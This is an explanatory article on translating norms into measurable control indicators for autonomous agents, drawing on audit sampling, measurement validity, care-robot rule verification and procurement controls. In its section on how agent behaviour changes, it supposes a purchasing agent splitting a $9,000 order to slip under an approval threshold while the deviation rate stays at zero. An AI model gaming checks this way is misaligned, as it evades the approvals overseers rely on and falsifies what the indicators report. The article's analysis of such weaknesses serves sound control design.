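# Translating abstract norms into measurable control indicators for autonomous agents

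## Norms, controls and indicators

An autonomous agent is a software system that chooses and carries out sequences of actions towards a goal with little human direction at each step. Organisations that deploy such agents expect them to follow norms, which are statements of what someone ought or ought not to do, drawn from law, professional standards, company policy or ethics. Many norms use words like "proper", "fair" or "reasonable", which describe qualities that can't be measured directly. Someone therefore has to decide which observable events will stand for the norm, and that decision determines what the organisation can later find out about its agent.

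An agent that buys supplies for a company may be instructed to purchase only what is "properly authorised". Its log records order numbers, suppliers, items, quantities, prices, the names of requesters and approvers, and the time of each step, but it has no field called "properly authorised". An engineer who wants one must build it from the other fields, for example by marking an order as authorised when the approver field holds a name and the approval came before the order. Commercial software works in much the same way. Microsoft's *Three-way matching policies* describes a set-up in which an administrator can only approximate the norm, by switching on invoice matching and choosing "Require approval" for invoices that show discrepancies.

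Such a substitute can fail in two ways. Under *AS 2315*, the audit sampling standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, a payment with no evidence of the required approval may still be properly authorised. Perhaps the manager agreed by telephone and nobody wrote it down. An indicator that counts this payment as a breach gives a false alarm. A missed violation occurs when an indicator counts conduct as compliant although it breaches the purpose of the norm. For example, the record may show an approver's name, but the approver had no say over that budget or saw a description that hid what the order was for.

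A control is a procedure or mechanism meant to prevent, detect or correct breaches of a norm. One example is a rule in the payment system that holds back any invoice without an approved order. This rule is also a runtime check, because it applies while the agent acts and before the action takes effect. A control indicator is an observable quantity, with a threshold, that people take as evidence that a control works and that the agent keeps the norm behind it. An example is "at least 98% of this quarter's payments had an approval dated before the order", where the threshold is 98%, the value at which the verdict changes. A rule is a bright-line test if a fixed, published number decides the question by itself. The mapping is the whole set of decisions that leads from the norm to the events, measures and thresholds. Validity is the degree to which the resulting indicator measures what the norm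 is about.

In auditing, PCAOB's *AS 1105* defines evidence as all the information an auditor uses in reaching a conclusion, including information that contradicts management's claims. The quality of evidence depends on its relevance to the point being tested and on its reliability, which in this standard means how trustworthy its source is. Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it. Asking staff whether a control works is never enough to conclude that it does. The same caution applies to agents. An agent's trace, the recorded sequence of its states or actions during a task, may contain the sentence "approval obtained", but an entry in a separate approval system that the agent cannot write to is much better evidence.

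### Risk indicators and control indicators

People can easily confuse measures of how much harm a company's agent could do with measures of how well its safeguards work. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapts risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power for developers of the most capable AI models, and it separates these two kinds of measure. Its key risk indicators are measurable proxies for a risk, such as a model's score on a set of dangerous tasks. Its key control indicators are proxies for the effectiveness of the measures against that risk, such as the number of interactions per month in which users get round a model's safeguards.

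Risk indicators and control indicators come in pairs. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must meet a threshold of its own. The two thresholds are set to keep risk within the developer's risk tolerance, the level of risk it commits not to exceed. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, the developer must protect it against theft to a specified level, so that the yearly risk of economic damage on a scale of $500 million stays below 1%. Any two of the risk threshold, the control threshold and the risk tolerance determine the third. If nobody knows how to improve the safeguards, the developer can only limit the model's capability. If the developer cannot meet the control threshold, it has to stop development until it can.

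For the purchasing agent, the value of the orders it places each week is a risk indicator, because more money at stake means a larger possible loss however well the approvals work. The share of payments that followed the approval rule is a control indicator. The company might pair the two by requiring that once weekly orders pass $50,000, no more than 1% of payments lack prior approval. Linking these numbers to an expected loss requires a model of how harm would come about, often with expert estimates at each step, and Campos and colleagues concede that such quantitative links are still hard to establish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also uses the vocabulary of risk and control indicators to assess the safety policies that AI companies publish.

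A good outcome cannot replace a control indicator. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), a US body for the auditing profession, cites the rule that an auditor must test a control directly and may not infer that it is effective just because other tests found no misstatements. A year without a bad purchase may mean that the approval rule stopped every bad order, or that nobody tried to place one.

### Four levels of measurement

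Political scientists have long had to measure concepts whose meaning they dispute, such as democracy. *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) sets out four levels that lead from such a concept to a number, and *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) applies a variant of this scheme to generative AI. In the table below, the middle column follows these two accounts, and the right-hand column applies the scheme to the purchasing agent.

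| Level | What it contains | For "properly authorised" |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | The whole range of meanings people attach to the idea | Someone had the power to buy, the money was there, the approver understood the request, nobody had a private interest in it |
| Systematised concept | One explicit definition | A person with delegated authority for the amount approved the item, supplier and price before the agent placed the order |
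| Instrument | The procedure that produces scores | A query that looks up the approver in the table of spending limits and compares two time stamps |
| Measurement | The scores | Order 1 passes, order 2 fails; 97% of the quarter's orders pass |

Each step down loses part of the norm. The definition in the second row leaves out private interests and the approver's understanding, perhaps for good reasons. The query in the third row also doesn't check that the item and price on the order are the ones the approver saw, which is probably an accident. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) treats validity problems as this kind of slippage between levels. It also offers a template for stating the task, which is to measure the amount of a concept in instances from a population. Here that is the share of properly authorised orders among all orders the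 agent placed in the quarter. To define the population, somebody must decide whether to include orders that the agent began and then cancelled.

Adcock and Collier insist on separating disputes about the concept from disputes about the measure. Whether proper authorisation should include freedom from private interest is a dispute about the definition, and inspecting the query cannot settle it. Wallach and colleagues also see a practical use for the separation, because it lets people who have a stake in the outcome but cannot read code argue about a written definition. Their running example is text that demeans social groups. They choose the groups, adopt a definition, and compile a list of linguistic patterns from the research literature, such as equating a group with an animal. Then they count how often each pattern occurs in a system's output and add up the counts.

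Machine-learning researchers, they argue, often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. The paid annotators for two widely used stereotyping benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, received only a high-level definition of a stereotype, so they had to rely on their own ideas about, for instance, whether a true generalisation about a group can be one. Small technical choices also affect what is measured. Anyone measuring how far a model repeats its training data must decide whether a match of 30 tokens (the word fragments that models process) counts as repetition or whether it takes 50, and the choice may matter in a copyright dispute.

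### Reliability and kinds of validity

In measurement theory, reliability means consistency, whereas the auditing standard uses the word in a different sense. If two reviewers sort the same hundred orders into authorised and unauthorised and disagree on thirty, the procedure is unreliable. Adcock and Collier associate reliability with random error and validity with systematic error, and they report an unresolved disagreement over whether scores with a lot of random error can be valid. Measures can certainly be reliable without being valid, and this is common in software. A query that checks only whether the approver field contains a name returns the same answer every time it runs, but it will always pass an order approved by an intern.

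Adcock and Collier found 37 adjectives that methodologists have attached to the word "validity". They regard the various tests as sources of evidence about a single property, as do Wallach and colleagues, who use seven. Face validity, the weakest of the seven, is whether the measure looks reasonable to somebody who knows the subject. A purchasing manager, for example, might see at once that the query ignores cancelled approvals. Content validity is whether the measure covers the important parts of the concept and combines them correctly. An indicator that checks the approver and the amount but not the supplier falls short of the definition in the table, and so does one in which a programming error drops a check from the total.

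Other tests compare the indicator with something outside it. To test convergent validity, the company could ask experienced auditors to judge two hundred orders by a method it already trusts, then check whether the query gives the same results. Discriminant validity requires that the indicator not simply track something else. If pass rates rise and fall with the share of departments that use electronic forms, the query may be measuring the use of forms. Wallach and colleagues cite a real case from tests of mathematical reasoning, in which models' results correlated with how often particular numbers appeared in their training data.

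An indicator has predictive validity if it forecasts related events that it does not itself measure. For example, orders that fail the query might later lead to more disputes with suppliers. Hypothesis validity is similar but starts from something people already know about the concept. The *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), the handbook of the US Government Accountability Office and the federal inspectors general, warns that agencies may record obligations (binding agreements that will lead to payments) for goods they have not ordered so that they can reserve the money, most likely just before a budget expires. If a measure of invalid obligations showed no rise at the end of the fiscal year, there would be reason to doubt it. Consequential validity concerns how measurement affects people and institutions. If a company publishes each manager's approval times, some managers will approve without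 reading.

### From an assertion to a deviation rate

Auditors have long derived measures from norms in a series of steps, and one such series covers a case similar to the purchasing agent's instruction. It starts with one of the assertions a company makes when it presents its accounts, that the recorded transactions took place during the period. PCAOB lists this assertion under "existence or occurrence". The auditor turns it into a control objective, which states what the company's controls should achieve. Here, the objective is that every recorded purchase is real. For federal agencies, GAO lists purchase orders and contracts as the usual evidence that the agency incurred an obligation, and receiving reports and invoices as the usual evidence for the payments that follow.

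The documents support only part of the objective, though. A purchase order alone does not prove any of the other conditions that GAO's manual sets for a valid obligation, which must serve the purpose for which the legislature voted the money, fall within the permitted time, stay within the amount voted, and comply with any other legal restriction.

The three-way match is the control that joins the documents. *Three-Way Match Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, from the University of Texas at El Paso, explains that the purchase order shows what the university ordered and at what price, the receiving document shows what arrived, and the invoice shows what the vendor is billing for. The university pays only when all three agree. Rockefeller University's *Two-Way and Three-Way Matches* says that the person who will use the goods signs the receiving report. The match works as evidence because different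 people normally create the three records, so a fictitious purchase requires more than one false record. If a single agent places the order, enters the receipt and processes the invoice, the three records will still agree, but their agreement will be very weak evidence that the purchase was real.

Organisations also differ in what they count as a match. GAO's *Title 7* (1995) reviewed payments made without a vendor's invoice and found them acceptable under adequate controls, including comparing the goods received with the order and preventing duplicate payments. At UTEP, contract services and recurring monthly charges need only one receipt, at the start of the fiscal year. This saves a lot of paperwork, but a successful match in November does not show that the cleaners came in October.

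To test the control, the auditor samples recorded payments and looks up the three documents for each. The auditor may inspect the documents for signs that the match took place, or independently repeat the match, which is called reperformance. A payment made without matching documents and without the approval the policy requires for exceptions is a deviation. Under the PCAOB sampling standard, a payment whose documents the auditor cannot find ordinarily counts as a deviation too. Because the sample is drawn from recorded payments, the test can expose purchases that never happened but not purchases that nobody recorded.

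The deviation rate is the number of deviations divided by the sample size, or the share of sampled cases in which the control did not operate as prescribed. The auditor compares it with a tolerable rate set beforehand. The PCAOB standard suggests 5% or less if the auditor plans to rely heavily on the control and has no other tests of it, and 10% or more if the auditor will rely on it less or has other evidence. Payments that skip the match are often correct, so errors in the accounts should be rarer than deviations.

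### What 59 clean items show

Attribute sampling estimates how many items in a population have a yes-or-no property, in this case "the match did not operate as prescribed". If the true deviation rate is 5%, one payment drawn at random is clean with probability 0.95, and 59 are all clean with probability 0.95 to the power 59, or about 0.0485. At higher rates, a clean sample of 59 is even less likely. An auditor who finds no deviations in 59 items can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. A sample of 58 is slightly too small, because the probability is then about 0.051, which exceeds the 0.05 limit for 95% confidence.

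The 95% confidence level means that the method would wrongly pass a population at or above the limit in fewer than 5% of samples. It does not mean that this particular set of payments has a 95% probability of being below the limit. Stricter limits require larger samples. A tolerable rate of 10% needs 29 clean items, and a rate of 1% needs 299.

Under the PCAOB standard, with a sample of 60 and a tolerable rate of 5%, the auditor can accept the control if there are no deviations, but two or more may make the risk unacceptable. Two in 60 is 3.3%, which is below the tolerable rate, but a population with a true rate of 5% would produce two deviations or fewer in about 42% of such samples, and one or none in about 19%. To tolerate one deviation with the same confidence as none in 60, the auditor needs a sample of 93.

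These figures hold if every payment has the same chance of selection and the population is large compared with the sample. They limit only the average rate over the whole period sampled. An auditor who applies the result to any one month, or to future months, also assumes that the rate is constant. Suppose the match works perfectly for eleven months and fails in 30% of December's payments. With equal monthly volumes, the rate for the year is 2.5%, and a random sample of 59 will contain no deviations about 22% of the time. The auditor would then correctly state that the rate for the year is below 5%, even though December's rate was 30%. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors should ideally use a method that can select items from the whole period. This protects against leaving December out altogether, but the average for the year can still hide December's failures.

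Sampling may be unnecessary for a software agent, since the PCAOB allows auditors to examine every item where they can automate the procedure effectively. This removes the risk of an unlucky sample, but the procedure may still not suit the objective. The sampling standard states that an auditor can test every transaction and still miss a material misstatement. Similarly, a complete log gives an exact deviation rate only for what the query measures, which may not match the objective.

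### How an agent's behaviour can change

A constant rate is a strong assumption for an agent, because its behaviour can change while the control stays the same. The company may replace the underlying model, and the new one may treat "urgent" as permission to order before asking. A new instruction, such as a request to cut delays, can have a similar effect. If the agent gains a tool for entering receipts, it can produce two of the three documents in the match. Campos and colleagues note that prompts, external tools and the software built around a model can significantly alter its capabilities without further training.

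Memory changes an agent's behavior more gradually. An agent that keeps notes between tasks may record which approver answers fastest and send everything to her. The company may also move the agent from stationery to service contracts, where one receipt covers the year. Each of these changes puts the old indicator in a new context, and Wallach and colleagues stress that a measure's validity has to be examined again whenever its context changes. The company therefore needs a baseline, a tested version of the control to compare later versions against.

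The agent may also adapt to the indicator. The PCAOB cautions auditors that people may carry out a procedure differently because someone is watching, but an agent can adapt without knowing that anyone is watching. If orders under $5,000 go through without a second approval, and the agent's training or notes favour purchases that go through quickly, it may start splitting a $9,000 order into two of $4,500. Both orders would match their receipts and invoices, so the deviation rate would stay at zero.

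## Methods for translating a norm, step by step

The purchasing agent could split its order without raising the deviation rate because somebody had decided to test each order separately. People can easily make such a decision without noticing. Researchers in philosophy, engineering and auditing have therefore proposed methods for translating a norm into a control in fixed steps and recording the choices made along the way. Most of these proposals are design studies, in which researchers build a translation for an example system and check that its parts fit together. Such studies can show that a translation can be built, but not that the controls prevent harm in daily use.

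### Values, norms and design requirements

In 2013 Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology, suggested that engineers draw up a three-layer hierarchy, with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. The Dutch research institute Delft Design for Values (2018) discusses one of his examples, housing for hens. The value is animal welfare, the norm is that hens should have enough living space, and the design requirement is 450 square centimetres per hen, a little under three-quarters of a sheet of A4 paper.

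In slides available from KNVI, the Dutch association of information professionals, van de Poel distinguishes conceptualisation, which clarifies what a value means in general, from specification, which makes it definite enough to guide decisions in a particular context. In the case of hen welfare, deciding that an animal fares well when it can satisfy its natural needs is conceptualisation and takes very little knowledge of hens, while working out how many square centimetres those needs require is specification and takes a good deal of knowledge about hens and cages. Each requirement in the finished hierarchy exists for the sake of a norm, and each norm for the sake of a value, so reading the hierarchy from the bottom up shows the reasons for it.

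Every step down the hierarchy is a choice. The figure of 450 square centimetres can't be deduced from "animal welfare matters" alone, because that statement contains no number and doesn't mention floor area. Somebody has to add premises about what welfare is, which needs deserve their own norms, and how much space is enough. A person who thinks welfare depends on how hens feel might measure stress instead, and Delft Design for Values asks whether a different concept of welfare would have led to different norms. A farmer could also accept the value and the norm but reject the number without contradiction.

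Designers have derived different requirements from the value of autonomy. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, guidance from a European project on digital farming, suggests that a system supporting autonomy should always show users their options and the pros and cons of each. It also notes that such requirements can't be deduced from the value itself. The designers of a care robot instead translated autonomy into a rule about whether the user agrees to a call for help. Both translations are reasonable, but a robot could meet either requirement without meeting the other.

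### Capabilities and proxies for a care robot

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) divides the translation into five stages: specifying the agent's capabilities, eliciting rules, checking the rules against each other, implementing them and verifying that the agent complies. Its running example is the care robot, a prototype with wheels and an arm, built to help a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. The robot helps the user cook a simple pasta dish, and it calls emergency support if there is a fire or if it finds the user lying on the floor. Its developers chose these two tasks with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer centre in Barcelona.

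The team begins by listing what the robot can perceive and do. This list determines which norms are relevant, since a camera that recognises a fall also raises questions about the privacy of the user and any visitors. Norms can also add to the list. If the robot can tell that someone is unwell, the duty of care implies that it should also be able to summon help. The entries are either events, such as a smoke alarm going off, or measures that the robot reads when needed, such as whether the user is busy. Later rules can refer only to these entries, so the team cannot write a rule about distress for a robot that cannot detect it.

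In the second stage, a group that may include ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, developers, regulators and users selects the principles that matter for the robot. For each principle, the group then finds a proxy that the robot can act on and links that proxy to a capability. For autonomy, the proxy is the user's assent, and the capability is voice recognition that detects it. Finally, the group writes rules in a small formal language. Every rule has a trigger and a response, often with a time limit, and may have exceptions that begin with "unless". Calinescu and colleagues give three rules for the robot, which the table below puts into plain words.

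| Rule | Trigger | Response | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | It is time for a meal | Tell the user within 10 minutes | If the user is occupied, remind them later |
| R2 | The smoke alarm sounds | Call emergency support within 2 minutes | None |
| R3 | Someone is on the floor | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | If the user does not assent, do not call for 4 minutes |

R1, the rule about meals, is also incomplete because it sets no limit on how often the robot may postpone the reminder. A user who is busy all afternoon could miss lunch even though the robot follows the rule. This would be a missed violation, because the rule is meant to ensure that a person with memory problems eats regularly.

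Assent is a convenient proxy for autonomy because the robot can ask and get an answer within seconds. But autonomy normally involves some understanding of the choice. A person who has just hit their head may refuse help because they are confused, and under R3 the robot would have to respect this refusal. The voice recognition might also mishear the answer. Calinescu and colleagues add that people may need to renew their consent only every few days or weeks, while a robot senses and decides in fractions of a second. The designers therefore have to decide how long an answer remains valid and how often the robot should ask again.

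### A fall followed by a smoke alarm

Rules written by people with such different backgrounds may conflict or overlap, so the third stage checks them formally. Calinescu and colleagues describe two kinds of software for this. One kind translates the rules into a mathematical notation for timed sequences of events. A model checker, a program that systematically explores the possible sequences, then looks for conflicts, which are pairs of rules that no robot could always obey together. It also finds redundant pairs, in which obeying one rule always means obeying the other.

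The other kind of software examines all the rules at once. People must list concerns, which are outcomes the robot must avoid, and core functions that must remain possible. The rules are insufficient if they allow any of the concerns, and over-restrictive if they block a core function.

R2 and R3 conflict when a user falls, refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off soon afterwards. Suppose the user falls at minute 0 and refuses help, so R3 forbids any call until minute 4. If the alarm sounds at minute 1, R2 requires a call by minute 3, and the robot cannot obey both rules. If the alarm sounds at minute 3, the call is due by minute 5, so the robot can wait until the ban ends at minute 4 and still call in time.

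More generally, let *s* be the number of minutes from the fall to the alarm, *d* the time allowed for the call after the alarm, and *b* the length of the ban. The robot cannot obey both rules if *s* + *d* is less than *b*, because the deadline passes while the ban is still in force. With the printed values *d* = 2 and *b* = 4, the rules conflict whenever the alarm sounds less than two minutes after the fall. If it sounds at exactly two minutes, the outcome depends on whether the ban includes its last moment.

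Calinescu and colleagues give different numbers in their text. They write that the conflict arises if the alarm sounds within three minutes of the fall, and they propose shortening the ban "from 3 minutes to 1 minute", but their table of rules lists a four-minute ban. With a three-minute ban, the rules would be impossible to obey together only if the alarm sounded within the first minute. The three minutes in the text may refer to the whole period in which R3 would stop the robot from calling immediately. The next table compares the versions.

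| Alarm after the fall | Call due by | Ban of 4 minutes (rule table) | Ban of 3 minutes (text) | Ban of 1 minute (revised rule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | Minute 2 | Impossible | Impossible | Call between minutes 1 and 2 |
| 1.5 minutes | Minute 3.5 | Impossible | Call between minutes 3 and 3.5 | Call at once |
| 3 minutes | Minute 5 | Call between minutes 4 and 5 | Call at once | Call at once |

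Shortening the ban to one minute removes the conflict, but so would any ban shorter than two minutes. The formal check can show that four minutes is too long, but not whether a person's refusal should count for 60 seconds or 90. Somebody has to decide that on other grounds. The revised rule also reduces respect for autonomy to a one-minute pause. After the ban ends, the rule neither requires nor forbids a call, so a robot that calls an ambulance against the user's wishes at minute 2 complies with it.

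Even the one-minute ban can stop the robot from calling in time if the alarm comes before the fall. If the alarm sounds, the robot waits, and the user falls 90 seconds later and refuses help, the robot has 30 seconds left to make the call, and the ban covers all of them. A robot that calls as soon as it hears the alarm can obey both rules, so this isn't a conflict by the researchers' definition, but R2 permits the robot to wait.

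Analysing the whole set of rules reveals a more serious problem with R3. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the exception always applies and the robot may never summon help for someone lying unresponsive on the floor, even though that is one of its main purposes. Calinescu and colleagues change the exception so that it applies only if the user is responsive and does not assent. The robot must then be able to detect whether the user is responsive, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and using image or speech recognition to look for a response. To correct the wording of the rule, the team therefore has to return to the first stage and define a new measure, which can itself be wrong.

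### From checked rules to a working robot

In the fourth stage, engineers connect the words in the rules to signals and actions in the robot's software. "Someone is on the floor" becomes the output of a fall detector, and "assent" becomes the result of a short dialogue. Engineers also label situations in the training data, such as falls with and without assent, as complying with the rules or breaking them. Runtime checks monitor the robot's perceptions and decisions and block forbidden actions. Because these checks are separate from the robot's main program, engineers can change them without retraining the whole system, for example when the emergency services introduce a new procedure.

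A rule's meaning can also change at this stage. Calinescu and colleagues describe a runtime check that blocks the emergency call unless the user assents or a higher-priority trigger, such as the smoke alarm, applies. Their revised rule, however, allows a call for an unresponsive user, limits the ban to one minute and ranks no rule above another. The description may be only a loose summary, but a programmer who followed it literally would bring back the fault that the consistency check had removed, and the robot would again leave an unconscious person without help.

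Verification, the fifth stage, compares a model of the robot's behaviour with the rules. In the researchers' example, a design team has accidentally made the robot finish its current task before it responds to an emergency. The verification tool finds a trace in which this breaks R3's four-minute limit. The user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients. The robot takes three minutes to abandon the task and another two to obtain assent and make the call, five minutes in total. The trace shows the engineers how long each step took.

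This kind of proof applies to a model drawn in RoboChart, a diagram language for robot software. Other tools can turn a verified model into code, so that the guarantees carry over to the program. But in the trace, the user's assent is a value that the model receives. The proof assumes that the real robot can understand somebody who is lying face down in a noisy kitchen, which is an empirical question. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to trace abstract capabilities down to low-level actions. They suggest detailed simulations of the robot and its surroundings, but add that researchers have not yet formally linked such simulations to the rules.

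If the team cannot complete a stage, even after going back to earlier ones, it should cancel the robot. This might happen because people disagree about the rules, an extra capability costs too much, or the robot has lost so many capabilities that it is no longer useful. Calinescu and colleagues count cancellation as a good outcome because it prevents the deployment of an agent that could violate human norms. Their paper sets out a process and surveys the tools for it, using the robot as an example. It reports no trial comparing robots built this way with others, so it is still unclear whether they treat the people who live with them better.

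### Seven parts of a control

Companies that deploy purchasing agents usually start from management standards and internal policies. In *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, Koch (2026) discusses standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, for AI management systems, and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute. These documents cover responsibilities, risks and processes, but Koch argues that they do not by themselves define which actions an agent's software should block, and that a company could satisfy such a framework while its agent had no meaningful runtime checks.

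Koch proposes a five-step method. A team takes an objective from a standard or policy, rewrites it as a structured record, judges how well it suits a runtime check, assigns it to a part of the system, and names the evidence and the person responsible. The structured record is a tuple (a fixed list of parts in a fixed order), written κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩. Koch fills it in for the rule that only approved vendors may receive purchase orders. The right-hand column of the table fills it in for another rule from the same case study, that purchases above EUR 5,000 require human approval.

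| Part | Meaning | Approved vendors only | Purchases above EUR 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Who acts | The procurement agent | The procurement agent, on behalf of a named requester |
| x | Type of action | Create a purchase order | Submit a purchase order |
| r | Protected resource or outside effect | The vendor record | The company's money and its commitment to the vendor |
| φ | Condition | The vendor is on the approved list | The order exceeds EUR 5,000 and has no valid human approval |
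| δ | Decision | Allow or deny | Escalate to a human, then allow or deny according to the answer |
| ε | Evidence | A signed record of the decision | An approval token, the requester's identity, a time stamp and an unalterable approval log |
| o | Accountable owner | Procurement | To be named, for instance the head of procurement |

For the EUR 5,000 rule, Koch specifies the approval gate, the check on the amount and the evidence, but doesn't name an owner. The company has to name one, because Koch's method requires an owner for every control. The company also chooses the amount, since Koch describes EUR 5,000 as illustrative and notes that neither ISO nor NIST implies any such figure.

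To fill in the condition, a team must decide details that are missing from the one-line policy, such as whether the EUR 5,000 limit includes tax and delivery, and which exchange rate applies to an order in dollars. A software subscription at EUR 500 a month costs EUR 6,000 over a year, so the team must decide whether it counts as one purchase above the limit or twelve below it. Split orders raise the same question. The team also has to define a valid approval, including whether requesters may approve their own purchases.

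The tuple is useful because it puts each of these answers where a reviewer can find it. Two departments that both claim to "require approval for large purchases" can compare their conditions and see that one doesn't cover subscriptions, though the tuple does not help them decide which condition is right.

### Which norms suit a runtime check

A runtime check can use only the information available before the action. Koch offers a rubric of six criteria for judging whether a norm suits this kind of check. In the procurement case, Koch gives the approval rule a high overall rating and gives a low one to the requirement that supplier ranking remain "fair, explainable, and contestable", with a short explanation of the ratings.

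| Criterion | Approval above EUR 5,000 | Fair, explainable and contestable ranking |
|---|---|---|
| When harm must be prevented | Before the order commits the company | Often visible only across many rankings |
| What the software can observe beforehand | The amount and the approval record | Prices and ratings, but perhaps not why a new supplier has no ratings |
| How definite the rule is | A number and a yes-or-no condition | Open to several interpretations |
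| How much judgement it takes | Little, once the terms have definitions | A great deal |
| Whether mistakes are reversible | Hard to reverse once the vendor has started work | A buyer can revise a ranking before signing a contract |
| How clear the evidence is | A token with a name and a time | An explanation that may not give the real reasons |

The word "fair" alone could mean several things. Suppose a small new supplier offers the lowest price but has no delivery record, and the agent ranks it below an older rival. One manager may regard this as fair because the agent applied the same formula to both firms. Another may object that no new supplier could ever build a record under that formula. A programmer who encodes either view as a runtime check is deciding a disputed question of purchasing policy, perhaps without realising it.

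"Contestable" is difficult for a different reason. A supplier can only challenge a ranking that already exists, so most of what contestability requires happens after the action: someone has to receive the complaint, review the ranking and be able to change it. A runtime check could easily verify in advance that every ranking comes with an explanation and an address for complaints. The check would give a clear result and good logs, but a company could pass it every day without ever changing a ranking in response to a complaint. Koch warns against such controls, which reduce a broad requirement to a misleading rule of thumb, and uses the term "policy fidelity" for whether a control has kept the meaning of the original objective.

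After scoring a norm, the team assigns it to one or more of four layers. The governance layer holds the aims, owners, thresholds and exceptions. The design layer limits what the agent can do, for example by giving it access only to procurement tools. The runtime layer checks individual actions, and the assurance layer contains audits, monitoring and incident reviews. Human judgement can be used at any layer, and Koch makes it the default for ambiguous or high-impact decisions. The team handles supplier ranking through the design of the ranking method, periodic audits and human review of exceptions. The evidence for these controls is audit reports, an explanation template and a register of exceptions.

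The other requirements in the case show why one norm often needs several layers. A check against the approved-vendor list works much better if the agent cannot reach other systems, so the company restricts its access before adding the check. The requirement that all actions be attributable and replayable means logging them while the agent works, but people can use the logs only afterwards. Koch rates this requirement medium to high.

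The layers also limit how much depends on a fallible check. Koch cites WebGuard, a test in which leading models of the time recognised fewer than 60% of high-risk actions on websites unless they had special safeguards. A check that compares an amount with EUR 5,000 avoids this weakness because no model has to judge the action. The WebGuard result is a reason not to assign open-ended norms to a runtime check just because a language model can produce a verdict on them.

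The rubric has no weights and no rule for combining the six judgements. If a ranking leads directly to a ten-year contract, the harm is hard to reverse, which favours early intervention, but the vagueness of "fair" counts against an automatic check. Koch's default would send the decision to a human. Two teams might still give the same norm different scores, and nobody has measured how often this happens.

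Koch, an independent researcher working alone, has not yet tested the method on a deployed agent. The paper relies on public summaries of the ISO standards and does not interpret the standards clause by clause. Koch proposes that future tests measure how many harmful actions the checks catch, how many harmless ones they block, and how much delay and extra work they cause. A tester would also ask whether the checks can follow a sequence of actions, whether an outsider can reconstruct which rule applied, and whether each control was in the right layer. Until then, the procurement case shows only that the method produces an orderly set of controls for a simple invented company.

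### Converting an audit programme at Siemens

*Continuous Monitoring of Business Process Controls* (Alles, Brennan and colleagues, 2018; first published in 2006) describes a pilot of a similar translation in the US internal IT audit department of Siemens Corporation. The department already had an approved audit programme that set out its auditors' procedures. The pilot team wanted software to carry out as many of these procedures as possible continuously.

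*Continuous IT System Auditing* (Walker, 2015), a University of Arizona master's thesis, describes an auditing problem at Siemens, which ran much of its business on SAP, a large business software package. Auditing one site took almost 70 person-days, and the audit department estimated that it could visit each site only once every two years. This was not often enough to comply with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 US law on corporate accounts and controls, and the department had to fix this without hiring more staff.

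The team followed the existing programme closely because this saved money and the company had already approved the programme. But the team could not convert it line by line. Alles and colleagues had to separate the procedures they could express formally from those they could not, which meant redesigning parts of the audit. In an invented example, a written procedure tells the auditor to check that no employee can both create a vendor and pay it, and to consider whether any exceptions are justified. Software can search the access rights for such employees every night, but it cannot judge whether an exception is justified, so the team has to split the procedure and leave the second half to a person.

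The monitoring software ran on top of Siemens' own system and could read its data but not change them. Read-only access is also a useful precaution for controls on autonomous agents, since a monitor that can change records could damage the evidence it is supposed to collect.

Alles and colleagues concluded that people grossly underestimate how far audit procedures and judgements can be formalised. The available percentages come from a thesis by Walker, who took them from earlier papers. Walker reports that about 50% of the controls needed little or no change, and that the team could make "an additional fourth" suitable by redesigning them. The total is 75% if this means a quarter of all controls, or 62.5% if it means a quarter of the remaining half. Walker also reports that the department first expected to automate 25% of its audit process and then found that it could automate 68% of audit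 actions. The 68% need not match the earlier totals because it counts actions rather than controls. These second-hand figures are rough, but both sets suggest that the team could convert more than half.

A share of actions is a poor measure of the share of work or of risk. Walker treats the 68% as a 68% saving in labour and calculates a benefit of more than $53 million in the first year. This would be correct only if the actions people still had to perform took no longer on average than the others. That seems unlikely, since quick, repetitive checks are usually the easiest to automate.

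The percentages don't show which procedures could not be automated. In a general comparison of traditional and continuous auditing, Walker assigns exceptions and procedures that require human judgement to people. At Siemens, the department expected part of the remaining 32% to become unnecessary, because automated tests collected evidence more often and did not vary with individual auditors' interpretations. That expectation is reasonable if an old procedure was only a poor substitute for frequent data. But if its purpose was to have an experienced person ask whether a transaction made sense, a daily test of something else does not replace it, however consistent the results.

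Continuous testing also brought the problem of too many alarms. An auditor who samples 60 payments has at most 60 exceptions to investigate. Software that tests 10,000 payments a day with a false alarm rate of 1% produces about 100 false alarms daily, and the staff may soon stop reading them. Alles and colleagues considered it critical to prevent such floods of alarms. They arranged the alarms in a hierarchy and sent each one to people with a particular role. Somebody therefore had to decide which alarms mattered most, and this decision affected what the company noticed as much as the tests did.

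Singh and Best (2019) later took a similar approach in *Design and implementation of continuous monitoring and auditing in SAP*. Their system turns business rules into adjustable controls and compares transactions with the expected results. They tried it in a simulation with a large sample of supplier payment records. Like the Siemens pilot, this is evidence that a team can turn written rules into tests that run on real business data. Finding out whether those tests also preserve the meaning of the rules would require a test of convergent validity.

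### Recording what a translation leaves out

All four methods leave some record of how people turned a norm into a control, but some records show more than others about the meaning lost in the process.

| Method | Record of lost meaning | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Van de Poel's hierarchy | The reason for each requirement, and the rejected alternatives if the engineers add them | The engineers who draw it up, with others able to object |
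| Calinescu and colleagues | Conflicts, redundancies, and rules that are too weak or too strict for the listed purposes | A group of experts, regulators and users, together with the developers |
| Koch | A question about policy fidelity, for which the tuple has no field | The organisation, with a named owner for each control |
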